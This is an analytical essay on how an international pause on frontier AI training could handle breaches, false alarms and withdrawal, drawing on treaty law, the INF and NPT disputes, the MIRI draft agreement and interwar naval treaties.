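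A head start of 100 days is almost half of the seven-month lead that Finke estimates for the United States. Suppose the length of a decisive head start is unknown and equally likely to be anything up to 400 days. A 100-day head start then has a 25% chance of being decisive, and with the original payoffs, the discount factor required to deter cheating rises from 0.5 to 0.67. At 200 days the chance is 50%, and even a perfectly patient government would expect to lose nothing by cheating.

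### What false alarms cost

More sensitive detection also produces more false findings of breach. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a false finding each quarter, and any finding ends the pause. Even if nobody cheats, the pause has about a 45% chance of lasting ten years, or 40 quarters (0.98^40). The five-year agreement in the example would have about a two-in-three chance of reaching its end.

If release requires two independent findings, the quarterly risk falls to 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, and the chance of lasting ten years rises to about 98%. But if the second panel starts when the first has finished and also takes 30 days, the head start grows from 100 days to 130. Real breaches also become harder to prove. If each panel would recognise one 80% of the time, both would do so only 64% of the time.

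The panels also have to be independent in practice. Two panels that study the same satellite picture or interview the same dishonest informant tend to make the same mistake. If a quarter of each panel's false findings come from a shared cause, the chance of lasting ten years drops to about 81%.

### Suspending the pause for a limited time

The parties could also make each false alarm less damaging by making their response temporary. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members promise to restrict output but can see only the market price, not each other's production. A low price might mean that somebody cheated or that demand was weak. The firms therefore agree that whenever the price falls below a trigger price, they will all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the cartel.

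In the model, no firm ever cheats. Every price war follows a fall in demand, and the firms know it. They have to fight the war anyway, because if they excused low prices, each would have a reason to overproduce. In Green and Porter's example, the price has a 2.5% chance each week of falling below the trigger and each price war lasts ten weeks, so there is about one price war a year. Those numbers are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s.

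In a pause on this model, a finding of breach would lift the cap for a set period instead of ending the agreement. With the same 2% risk per quarter and six-month suspensions, the cap would be in force about 96% of the time in the long run. But the suspension has to be long enough to deter a breach. In Slantchev's game, one period of retaliation is never enough, because the violator loses only as much as it gained and loses it later. Two periods are enough if the discount factor is at least 0.62. On those payoffs, a violator with a 100-day head start should face at least 200 days of retaliation.

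The comparison with a cartel fails when the suspension ends, because prices can return to their earlier level but the models laboratories trained in the meantime still exist. After two or three suspensions, the parties might have done much of the development they had agreed to postpone. Penalties are therefore a better form of limited retaliation than release from the pause. A government can stop chip shipments for 200 days and then resume them without advancing the frontier. Firms in Green and Porter's cartel model cannot do this, because the model assumes they have no way to punish one suspect alone.

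The firms in Green and Porter's model can coordinate only because they all see the same price. An automatic response to a breach should likewise depend on a finding that every party receives, not on one government's secret intelligence. Green and Porter also cite Porter's result that a cartel does best if it gives up some profit in normal times, because it then needs fewer and shorter price wars. Similarly, a pause with a somewhat higher cap might last longer because a party would have less to gain by breaking it.

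### What treaty law allows

If the agreement has no clause on breach, Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* governs any "material breach", meaning a repudiation of the treaty that the convention does not permit or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. A compute cap is clearly essential to a pause, and the definition sets no minimum size for a violation, so a training run 1% over the cap might qualify. Lawyers disagree about whether trivial violations count.

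In a treaty between two parties, a material breach by one entitles the other to terminate the treaty or suspend it, in whole or in part. The rules are more complicated when there are more parties:

- The other parties can suspend or terminate the treaty by unanimous agreement, either for everyone or only in their relations with the violator.
- A party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
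- Any party except the violator can suspend the treaty for itself if a breach of this type of treaty radically changes every party's position.

A hidden training run probably changes every party's position. In a pause among twenty states, a single breach might therefore let each of the other nineteen free itself from its obligations without consulting the rest. Drafters who think this too fragile can write a different rule, because Article 60 lets a treaty set its own rules on breach.

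Termination frees the parties from any duty to keep performing the treaty. Suspension lifts that duty temporarily, leaves the rest of the legal relationship in place and requires the parties to avoid acts that would obstruct the treaty's resumption. Suspension seems the better choice for a pause, particularly because it can be partial. After a breach, Washington could suspend the cap and keep the inspections, which an ordinary withdrawal would not allow. Beijing might refuse to admit inspectors on those terms. It could also argue that a large American training run obstructs the resumption of the cap, and that would be hard to deny.

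Both remedies are slow. Under Article 65, the injured state must notify the others of its claim and what it proposes to do, then wait at least three months for objections, except in cases of "special urgency". A 90-day wait would lengthen the head start in the example from 100 days to 160. If the violator objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement, and if they find none within 12 months, either can begin a conciliation procedure. Washington would no doubt plead special urgency, but a deadline in the agreement would be safer.

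### The INF Treaty from 2014 to 2019

The most relevant breach dispute in arms control concerned the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to ban land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, Russia probably began secret work on a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. American officials had noticed suspicious activity by 2008 and raised it with Russia in 2013. In July 2014 the State Department announced its finding that Russia had violated the treaty.

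The director of national intelligence, Daniel Coats, later explained how Russia had disguised the tests. Russia first flew the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for a missile intended for ships or aircraft. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Together the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. An AI developer might similarly divide a large training run into stages that each stay below the cap. The MIRI draft partly covers this by setting a separate, lower limit of 10^23 operations for further training of an existing model.

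Russia denied the violation throughout. The treaty's Special Verification Commission, which existed to handle such disputes, met in November 2016 and December 2017 but did not resolve this one. Washington tried penalties in December 2017. It announced economic measures against the organisations that made the missile, began research on an American equivalent, and promised to stop both if Russia complied. The White House later counted nearly six years of diplomacy and more than 30 meetings. Russia had begun deploying the missile in December 2016, and by January 2019 it had four battalions with nearly 100 missiles, according to Western officials cited in *US to Suspend INF Treaty Obligations* (Chin, 2019).

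In January 2019 Russia offered to display the missile if the United States would show that its launchers in Romania could not fire banned missiles. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missiles. American officials pointed out that seeing a missile in its canister would not show how far it could fly. Inspectors of an AI pause would have the same difficulty with an idle data centre. They would need its records, and perhaps a way to rerun declared work and check that the results match.

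The United States used both available legal routes to leave the INF Treaty. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach on 4 December 2018 and gave it 60 days to comply. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations immediately, relying on customary law. The same day it gave six months' notice under the treaty's withdrawal clause, as *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019) records. PISM's *The U.S. Suspends INF Treaty, Begins Withdrawal from the Agreement* noted that the suspension would let the United States test banned missiles before the notice period ended. A notice period therefore gives little protection if a party can allege a breach and suspend at once.

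Russia also suspended the treaty. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), Russia's foreign minister said the United States had been in breach since 1999, when it began testing armed drones that resembled the forbidden missiles. No neutral body ruled on either country's claim. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

The decision took more than four and a half years from the American finding to the suspension, far longer than the 30 days in the head-start example. Detection matters most only when the decision has a deadline. The United States could wait because, as Defense Secretary James Mattis said in early 2017, the violation gave Russia no significant military advantage, but a party to an AI pause could not count on the same being true of a breach.

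The threat of release did not bring Russia back into compliance. The Arms Control Association's *INF Treaty Suspension Opens the Door to New Missile Pursuits* pointed out that carrying it out helped Russia by leaving it free to deploy the 9M729 and develop further missiles. The United States also had a reason to leave that was unrelated to the violation. PISM mentions the American view that the treaty hampered efforts to counter China, which was not a party and had built up missiles of this type, so it is hard to tell from outside how much of the decision was a response to the breach.

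### Penalties and force in the MIRI draft

Under the MIRI draft, a breach leads to measures against the violator, while the other parties remain bound by the cap. This fits its drafters' belief that superintelligence would threaten everyone, no matter who built it. If they also want to exclude the right to suspend under Article 60, the treaty should exclude it expressly.

Under Article XI, a party with a concern notifies the other party, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. Scher and colleagues took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and think even five may be too long. If the answer does not settle the matter, the complaining party can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. The accused party must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's decision.

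If the Council finds a violation, it can:

- require additional monitoring or restrictions on AI activities;
- require the violator to give up AI hardware;
- call for sanctions;
- recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII.

These are sensible steps, but the procedure would probably fail if the United States or China committed the breach, which is the case that matters most. The Council initially consists of those two countries and takes such decisions by consensus, so either can block an inspection or a finding against itself. The draft also sets no deadline for the Council's decision, so it could be delayed indefinitely even though the early steps take only days. The procedure would work better against a smaller party without a seat on the Council.

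A party can use Article XII without the Council's approval, which avoids this problem. The article applies when there is credible evidence that a state or other actor is trying to develop superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The draft presumes that any unauthorised development exceeding the training limits has that aim. Except in emergencies, a party should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may then sabotage AI development through cyber operations, seize chips or destroy facilities by military force. Any such action must be necessary and proportionate, and must stop once the threat has gone. The acting government must publish its targets and its conditions for stopping as soon as security permits.

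Under these rules, the United States would need China's consent to require extra monitors in a Chinese data centre, but would not need it to bomb the data centre. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, again by consensus, so the attacker can block an adverse finding. The other parties agree in advance not to treat a justified attack as aggression and not to retaliate.

Either country seems unlikely to keep that promise after a strike on its own territory. Scher and colleagues cite precedents including the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran and the 2025 air strikes on Iran, but neither country had nuclear weapons. Force also makes false alarms much more serious, since a government can lift sanctions when a finding proves wrong but can't undo an air strike. Scher and colleagues call force a last resort, and argue that open rules limit misuse better than leaving the threat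 unspoken. That argument is stronger when the target is a small holdout than when it is one of the two main parties.

Other parts of the draft contain more useful measures, which don't require anyone to prove a breach. The technical body can order a pause in a declared training run that shows worrying capabilities, and chips must be switched off if inspectors can't establish what they are being used for. Either Council member could currently veto these measures. But the draft also lets the head of the technical body change the training limits immediately when delay would be dangerous. Such a change can last thirty days, after which it needs the Council's approval. A temporary shutdown of a suspected site could follow the same rule, with no veto during the thirty days.

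The parties could then match the response to the strength of the evidence. After a credible complaint, the suspected site would shut down and inspectors would visit. One finding of breach would trigger penalties for a fixed period, but releasing the other parties from the pause would require a second, independent finding. With the error rates assumed earlier, false findings would lead to penalties a little less than once every ten years on average, while the chance of a mistake ending the pause over ten years would stay near 2%. Because the suspected chips would already be off, the second panel's extra 30 days would help the violator only if it had another, undiscovered data centre.

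### Who decides under Plan A

Plan A has less procedure than the MIRI draft. It would make each country's research and computing visible to the other, and would leave each able to destroy the other's computing if the deal broke down. Critics object that it has no agreed way to settle disputes before the deal reaches that point. In the published scenario, governments argue and bargain over a contested training practice, which counts as unsafe if most nations, weighted by bargaining power, think it is.

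The critics compare this with nuclear deterrence, where radar can show that missiles are on their way. Evidence of a dangerous AI project would be a disputed expert judgment, so neither government could be sure when the other would act. One government might also use the threat for an unrelated purpose, such as damaging the other's economy if it depended more on AI. A government that has to accept this risk will want to see the rules first. The critics also suspect that the rules were left out deliberately, since a procedure that suited Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing.

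The group behind Plan A has replied that it debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. It maintains that transparency and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even if governments had to handle each dispute as it arose. This is a fair argument for preferring Plan A to no deal, but it does not help an official who has to advise on whether to sign. The critics may also be too pessimistic about the chances of agreeing on a procedure. When they sign, neither government knows whether it will later be the accuser or the accused, so both have some reason to want a panel that can recognise a real breach and clear an innocent party.

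## Writing a withdrawal clause

A government may want to leave a pause when it has no breach to cite, or when it doesn't want to spend months proving one. Most arms control treaties since 1963 have a withdrawal clause for such cases, with nearly the same wording. The best known is Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement that lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids the other parties to acquire them. Only North Korea has ever used Article X, and its withdrawal exposed gaps that the drafters of an AI pause could close in a few lines.

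### What Article X requires

Under the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (official text from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA), a party may leave if it "decides that extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have endangered its supreme interests. It must give every other party and the UN Security Council three months' notice, stating what the events were.

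The word "decides" seems to leave the judgment to the government that wants to withdraw. The United States took that view in 2005, when it called withdrawal a sovereign right. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), an American and a Soviet who helped negotiate the treaty, disagree in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*. They argue that the duty to give reasons implies that the Security Council and the other parties may judge whether the reasons are good enough. They add that the United States had taken a different position when it negotiated the treaty.

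The formula comes from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The British and American draft listed specific grounds for leaving, such as another party breaking its obligations, or a state outside the treaty carrying out nuclear explosions that might endanger the withdrawing state. A state that wanted to leave could call a conference of the parties to assess the situation. The outside state the drafters had in mind was China, which tested its first bomb in 1964. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, wanted no wording that hinted at China and preferred a general right to leave when a treaty threatened a country's supreme interests. The negotiators compromised on "extraordinary events".

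When the Americans and Soviets reused the formula for the NPT, they added a requirement that a withdrawing state notify the Security Council and give its reasons. Brazil asked why the Council should have any part in a state's leaving a treaty. The Soviet delegate replied that the Council could keep the peace more effectively if it heard the reasons directly from the state concerned. Article X gives the Council only a warning and an explanation. The Council can order a state to delay or abandon a withdrawal that threatens the peace, but this power comes from the UN Charter and is subject to the veto.

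In a pause between the United States and China, which both hold that veto, the notice should go to the other party and to the technical body that runs the inspections. The rejected draft of 1963 is a better model for the grounds for withdrawal than the compromise. An AI agreement could name as grounds a finding of breach, training above the cap by any state outside the agreement, or a technical discovery that makes the cap meaningless. Experts can check whether any of these has happened, which is not possible for a claim that a country's supreme interests are in danger. The agreement would still have to include the general "supreme interests" ground, because a government with some other pressing reason will leave whether or not the list covers it. But the agreement could require that government to explain itself at a conference of the parties before it leaves.

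### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985. In a defence of the country's later withdrawal, the state news agency, KCNA (2003), said the Soviet Union had made membership a condition of supplying nuclear technology. North Korea accepted inspections only in 1992, almost five years after the treaty's deadline. IAEA inspectors came six times between May 1992 and February 1993, and concluded that the country had probably separated more plutonium than it had reported. When they asked to see two more sites, North Korea refused, calling them military bases with no nuclear function. The IAEA's board backed the inspectors in February 1993.

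On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It cited Team Spirit, a joint American and South Korean military exercise, and said the inspectors were not impartial. During the notice period it allowed no ordinary inspections, though it let the International Atomic Energy Agency change the tapes and batteries in its monitoring equipment.

North Korea's withdrawal would have taken effect on 12 June. On 11 June, after several rounds of talks, North Korea and the United States issued a joint statement. The United States promised not to use or threaten force, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary.

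The NPT has no provision for suspending a withdrawal notice. North Korea said that it had a "unique status" and owed the IAEA only enough access to keep the monitoring equipment running. KCNA quotes an American official and the head of the IAEA as acknowledging this status. The Agreed Framework, which North Korea and the United States made in October 1994, prolonged the ambiguity. North Korea froze its reactors in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of modern power reactors, and did not have to accept full inspections until a significant part of those reactors had arrived. By 2003 the builders had only prepared the site.

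American officials accused North Korea of a secret uranium programme in October 2002, and the following month Washington decided to stop the oil shipments. North Korea ordered the inspectors out, and they left on 31 December, according to Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It argued that it had served all but one day of the three-month notice period in 1993.

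This argument was weak because general treaty law lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect, but has no rule for pausing the notice period and resuming it a decade later. Reviving the old notice also left North Korea with its original reasons. Bunn and Timerbaev point out that the military exercises were routine, that the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991, and that the inspectors' alleged bias had little to do with the spread of nuclear weapons. By 2003 North Korea could have made a better case by citing American media reports from March 2002 that Washington had designated it as one of seven possible nuclear targets. A new notice on that basis would have fitted the wording of Article X more easily, and would have taken effect on 10 April 2003.

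The other governments responded slowly. In 1993 the Security Council had only called on North Korea to admit inspectors, because China would not support anything stronger. Bunn and Rhinelander note in *NPT Withdrawal* that North Korea's 2003 claim left the Council one day to act instead of three months. More time would probably not have helped. China and Russia wanted negotiations, and the Council did nothing. VOA, the American broadcaster, reported that Japan considered North Korea still bound by the treaty because Tokyo had never received official notice. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, wrote that 10 April, when a new three-month notice would have run out, passed with "a whimper". The Council imposed sanctions in October 2006, after North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon.

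The other parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty still do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal as legally valid, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, written during the treaty's 2026 review conference. This has made little practical difference, since North Korea has nuclear weapons and admits no inspectors.

An AI pause agreement could avoid much of this confusion. A withdrawal notice should lapse if the government revokes or suspends it, so that a later withdrawal requires a full new notice period. One named official should record each notice and publish the date it takes effect, which would rule out arguments like Japan's. Inspections should continue in full until that date, and a government that turns inspectors away should be in breach.

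North Korea also gave notice within weeks of the board's demand for access. If China gave notice a week after inspectors asked to see a suspected data centre, the inquiry should continue. The clause could delay the withdrawal until the panel has reported, by up to perhaps 60 extra days. Without a limit, the other side could keep a government in the pause by filing one complaint after another.

### Holding a departing state to its past

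Changing Article X would be hard. An amendment needs a majority of all the parties, including every recognised nuclear power and every party on the IAEA's board, and it binds only the states that ratify it. A state planning to leave would be very unlikely to ratify. So when several governments tried to tighten the rules at the treaty's 2005 review conference, most of them asked for an agreed interpretation of the existing text.

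Bunn and Timerbaev describe the proposals. Japan and the United States wanted a state that left to remain responsible for violations it had committed as a member, as a panel of former world leaders advising the UN had already suggested. The European Union wanted any nuclear equipment and material that a state had acquired for peaceful purposes to stay under inspection after it left. Anything from foreign suppliers would be frozen and then dismantled or sent back. The panel also proposed that a notice of withdrawal trigger an immediate check on whether the state had been complying. Russia supported making states more accountable for deciding to leave but opposed any revision of the treaty.

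The rule on returning equipment would have achieved little against North Korea. The Soviet Union had trained North Korean engineers in the 1950s and supplied a research reactor in 1964, two decades before North Korea joined the treaty. North Korea then learned to mine its own uranium and build its own reactors. It had hoped to gain a large Soviet power plant by joining, but that project ended after a land survey.

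The same limit would apply to chips. If the United States shipped chips to China under the agreement, it could require China to return or disable them before leaving, because China would have obtained them by promising restraint. That requirement would not cover chips that China already owned or made itself. Liability for past violations is easier to arrange. If a panel had found a breach and imposed a 200-day ban on chip sales, the ban could run its full term even if the violator left. Of these obligations, continued inspection would help the other parties most, but a state that has left has little reason to allow it unless it gets something in return, such as the right to inspect them.

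None of the 2005 proposals passed, because that conference ended without any substantive agreement. The subject has stayed on the agenda. The Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing “Vienna issues”* (2024), a working paper from eleven countries including Australia and Canada, listed discouraging withdrawal among its themes, and the United Nations expected the 2026 conference to consider measures on withdrawal.

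That conference closed on 22 May 2026 without an outcome document, the third in a row to do so. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the main obstacle was a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, but Iran rejected it and objected that an earlier passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its facilities had been removed. The conference's president had also dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons programme, apparently because Russia objected. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) adds that Russia, China and Iran blocked even a procedural decision on improving the reviews. The next conference is in 2031, so Article X will probably keep its 1968 terms until at least then.

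Iranian politicians threatened to leave the treaty in 2025 and again in 2026. Members of parliament began preparing a withdrawal bill in June 2025, after the Israeli strikes. But Iran remained a party, and the threat may have been more useful to it than leaving would have been. If Iran did give notice, it would have far better reasons than North Korea had, because the United States, itself a party to the treaty, bombed sites that were under inspection. A stricter test of a state's reasons would therefore do little to keep Iran in. It matters much more what Iran would be allowed to do with its enriched uranium after leaving, and Article X has no rule on that.

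Drafters who want to authorise force against forbidden AI projects should consider that using it could lead the target to withdraw. If one party sabotaged another's data centre, the targeted government could cite the sabotage as an extraordinary event, and its public would probably want to leave the agreement.

### Leaving before a war and during one

The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002 caused no dispute about its validity. The United States gave Russia six months' notice in December 2001, stated its reasons and left on schedule the following June. Russia thought the decision was a mistake but had no grounds to contest it, because the treaty had only two parties and gave the Security Council no role.

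START II, a treaty on deeper cuts to long-range nuclear weapons, failed when the United States left the ABM Treaty, because Russia's parliament had made it conditional on that treaty. Bunn and Timerbaev think the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which replaced START II, was probably one of the concessions Washington made for leaving. A pause on AI would presumably come with side deals on chips or trade, and each needs a sentence on whether it survives a withdrawal from the pause.

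More recently, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the convention banning anti-personnel landmines, citing the threat from Russia. The convention requires six months' notice, but a departing state that is in an armed conflict when the six months end stays bound until the conflict is over. None of the five was at war, so the delay didn't apply to them. Ukraine, which was at war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention instead, although the convention doesn't provide for suspension. Finke mentions that the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons has a similar wartime rule, with 12 months' notice.

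The rule exists because an army is most tempted to lay mines when it is fighting. However, a clause that blocks withdrawal during a war gives a government that fears one a reason to withdraw before it starts. Ukraine's decision suggests that a state under attack will find another way to escape its obligations. A wartime delay seems even less suited to an AI pause. If the United States and China went to war, inspections would presumably stop at once, and neither government would keep to a cap once it could no longer verify the other's compliance.

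### Article XV of the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft has the most demanding withdrawal clause of any AI proposal so far. Article XV makes the agreement unlimited in duration and repeats the supreme-interests wording. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice to the technical body that runs the inspections. Oddly, the article omits the duty to state what the extraordinary events were, although a departing government could easily provide that explanation and it would give the other states something to negotiate about.

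During the 12 months, the departing state must help the others certify that it will be unable to develop or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must either send every covered chip cluster abroad, to a place the Executive Council approves, or make the chips permanently inoperable. The same applies to advanced chipmaking equipment. Once the state has left, it remains exposed to sabotage and military force under Article XII.

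Suppose the United States gave notice under these terms on 1 January 2029. By the end of the year it would have to export or destroy nearly every data centre chip it had, including those that only run existing models, because the threshold for a covered cluster is the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the draft from May 2026, puts the cost of that much hardware at roughly $500,000 and compares it to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The United States would also lose its seat on the Council, and so the power to block a finding that an attack on American facilities was justified.

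In return, the United States would no longer have to admit inspectors or police its own researchers. It is hard to call this a right to leave, because the prohibition still applies to a state that gives up its membership, and that state ends up with fewer chips than it was allowed as a member.

Scher and colleagues write that a state which withdraws gives up any right to AI infrastructure, and they acknowledge that their terms go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties. They justify the terms by the danger itself and by the risk that if one country left to race, others might follow. They think disarming the departing state first would make it less likely that others would need to attack it. They cite the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea in 2006 as a precedent for coercion after withdrawal. But those sanctions followed a nuclear test, and most governments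 thought that North Korea had never validly left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Some clause like this follows from their view of the danger, since a treaty against something that might kill everyone can hardly let a member resume work on it after a year's wait. The European proposals for the NPT had a similar aim, but they covered equipment a state had acquired for peaceful use under the treaty's rules. Article XV also covers chips that American companies designed and paid for before the agreement existed.

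The clause would also be hard to carry out, because it depends on the cooperation of a government that has just decided its supreme interests require it to leave. That government would have to give up its chips just when it believed it needed them most. It might well keep them and start training, which would turn a lawful withdrawal into a breach. If it were China or the United States, it would still sit on the Council during the notice period and could refuse to approve any destination for the chips. Scher and colleagues mention stronger arrangements that would work without the departing state's help, such as keeping important hardware in third countries.

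Critics doubt that any superpower would sign. They see the draft as asking a country to hand power to a body and never be able to take it back. They point out that the Soviet Union rejected an arrangement after the Second World War even though the United States would have given up its nuclear weapons to UN control.

The drafters reply that the agreement is meant for a time when at least some world leaders are seriously worried about superintelligence. Members would then stop AI hardware from reaching non-members. A government could join and get chips to run existing models, or stay out and either get none or risk having its projects disrupted, so leaving would have little appeal. The drafters also concede that withdrawal terms are outside their expertise and that they have little confidence in the ones they wrote.

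That reply is convincing for a country that imports its chips. It is less convincing for the United States and China, which can design and make their own and would be enforcing the embargo on everyone else. It also depends on leaders staying worried. A withdrawal clause matters mainly when a later government no longer shares the signing government's beliefs, and a president who thinks the danger is exaggerated will not be deterred by the reasoning that persuaded a predecessor. The negotiators would know this and would ask what their country could do under a successor who disagreed with them. Article XV would leave it almost no lawful options.

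### How long the notice should be

Finke recommends a notice period of 4 months, a third of the period in the MIRI draft. The two figures answer different questions.

Finke considers a holdout that has just acquired enough chips to train at the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. If the parties withdraw, their withdrawal needs to take effect in time for them to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, and the fastest completed construction of a frontier facility took about 4, so Finke sets the notice period at 4 months, which is fairly short for a treaty. Finke assumes that the parties cannot prevent or predict the holdout's growth, and that construction does not get faster.

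Four months is a maximum on this reasoning, and probably too high a one, because the parties will not give notice on the day construction starts. If construction takes B days, and the parties need d days to notice it, c days to decide and r days to restart their own training, the longest notice N that keeps them on time is

N ≤ B − d − c − r.

If an outsider takes 120 days to build, and it takes 30 days to detect the construction, 14 to decide and 10 to restart, the notice period can be at most 66 days. If construction takes the full 12 months, the limit is 311 days. The limit therefore depends mostly on how fast an outsider can build, which nobody will know years in advance.

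It also depends on the cap. Finke assumes a limit near the size of a current frontier run, which needs a very large data centre. The MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 operations is far lower. A thousand of the chips in the earlier example could complete a run of that size in 29 days. They would draw about 0.7 megawatts and might fit into an existing building. Under that cap, the construction of a gigawatt data centre does not indicate when an outsider could match what the parties may train.

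But an outsider that matches the cap has not overtaken the parties, because they still have the larger models they trained before the pause. To overtake the parties, it might need a training run of 10^26 operations, which would take the same thousand chips almost eight years. So Finke's method still makes sense for a low cap, provided B is the time an outsider needs to build a model that could surpass the parties' older ones.

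The 12 months in the MIRI draft are for removing the departing state's chips. Removal takes a minimum amount of time, and a longer period is safer. A country with three million chips would have to ship or disable about 8,200 a day to finish in a year, and 25,000 a day to finish in four months. No single notice period can serve both purposes well. Under the assumptions above, parties that had to give a year's notice would not be training again until almost 300 days after the outsider's data centre opened. With 66 days' notice, there would not be enough time to remove or disable a large country's chips before it left.

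| Purpose of the notice | Whom it protects | What determines the length | Resulting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a holdout (Finke) | The parties, against an outsider | The outsider's construction time, less the time to notice, decide and restart | At most 4 months, or 66 days in the example |
| Disarming the departing state (MIRI draft) | The remaining parties, against the one that leaves | The time needed to remove or disable its chips | At least 12 months |
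| Restarting at the same time | The remaining parties, against the one that leaves | The time needed to switch installed chips back to training | Days |

Construction time matters little when the parties are worried about each other, because their chips stay installed during the pause. A state that withdrew without disarming could switch those chips from running old models to training new ones within days of its obligations ending. A notice period based on construction time would give the other parties no protection after it ended.

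When one state withdraws, the remaining parties would be protected if they were released from the cap on the same day. In a two-party agreement this happens automatically, because either party's withdrawal ends the agreement. In a larger agreement, the remaining parties stay bound to one another unless the text releases them. If they needed 30 days to agree on lifting the cap and 10 more to restart, the departing state would have a 40-day head start. The clause should therefore let any party treat itself as released from the cap when another party's withdrawal takes effect.

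With that rule in place, the remaining parties need only enough notice to prepare a restart, check that the departing state is still complying, and try to persuade it to stay. Three months seems about right. In 1993 that was long enough for the United States and North Korea to reach an agreement, though they used all but one day of it. A much longer period would add risk, because the departing government has already decided that it wants to train. Over a year, a hidden data centre with 10,000 chips could complete 12 runs at ten times the MIRI cap. A three-month period would also give states less reason to invent a breach in order to leave faster. If release for a breach takes two findings that take 30 days each, a false complaint would save only about a month.

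The clause could give a withdrawing state 60 days from its notice to return any chips it received as part of the bargain, while inspectors are still in its data centres to count them. That would recover much less than the MIRI draft demands, but a government might actually comply.

Three months' notice would still be too slow against the fastest outsider. In the example, the parties would resume training 24 days after the outsider's data centre opened, and withdrawing would end their inspections of each other. Shortening the notice to 66 days would remove the delay, but the inspections would still end, so the agreement needs a way to raise the cap without anyone withdrawing.

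## Providing for states and companies that never join

An escalator clause raises a treaty's limits to match what a holdout builds, while inspections and the other obligations continue. Drafters could instead make the whole pause provisional, so that it lapses if a named holdout has not joined by a certain date. They could also treat the holdout's progress as grounds for releasing members from all their obligations, or keep the cap and press the holdout to join or stop. The great naval powers tried most of these approaches between the world wars. In 1938 three of them used an escalator clause in response to Japan, which had left the earlier naval treaty and refused to disclose what it was building.

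### The Washington Treaty and Japan's departure

In the Washington Treaty of 1922, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop competing in capital ships, which were mainly battleships. The treaty allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches in calibre.

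The five signatories of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty owned the world's main fleets, and the treaty had no escalator clause letting them exceed its limits if an outsider built up its navy. Under Article XXI, a party that felt threatened by changed circumstances could call a conference, but any amendment required mutual agreement. The treaty also limited how far the parties could arm outsiders. Under Article XV, a shipyard in a party's territory could not build an outsider a warship larger than the parties could build for themselves. Article XVIII prohibited selling or giving warships to any foreign navy.

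On 29 December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty. Under Article XXIII, the treaty would last until at least the end of 1936, and ending it required two years' notice. One party's notice ended it for all five. Japan's notice, reprinted in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), came two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that his government wanted to abolish the ratios, which limited its battle fleet to 60% of the American or British total. Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly and acted alone when they refused. Saito added that Japan had no intention of "naval aggrandisement". In *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, Hull (1934) regretted the decision but accepted that any nation may decline to renew a treaty.

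The most dangerous holdout from an AI pause might likewise be a former party, so a pause among many states should apply its escalator to states that have left as well as to those that never joined.

### The escalator of 1930

The naval powers wrote their first escalator clause into the London Treaty of 1930, four years before Japan gave notice. The treaty extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not accept that part. It bound only the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan, which left Britain near two navies with no limits on those ships.

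Article 21 of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (text from NavWeaps) let a party build extra tonnage if new construction by an outsider materially affected its security "in the opinion of that Party". It had to notify the other parties of the increase it needed and the reasons, and they could then make a proportionate increase in the same type of ship. The parties had to consult each other promptly, but they could build without waiting for the result.

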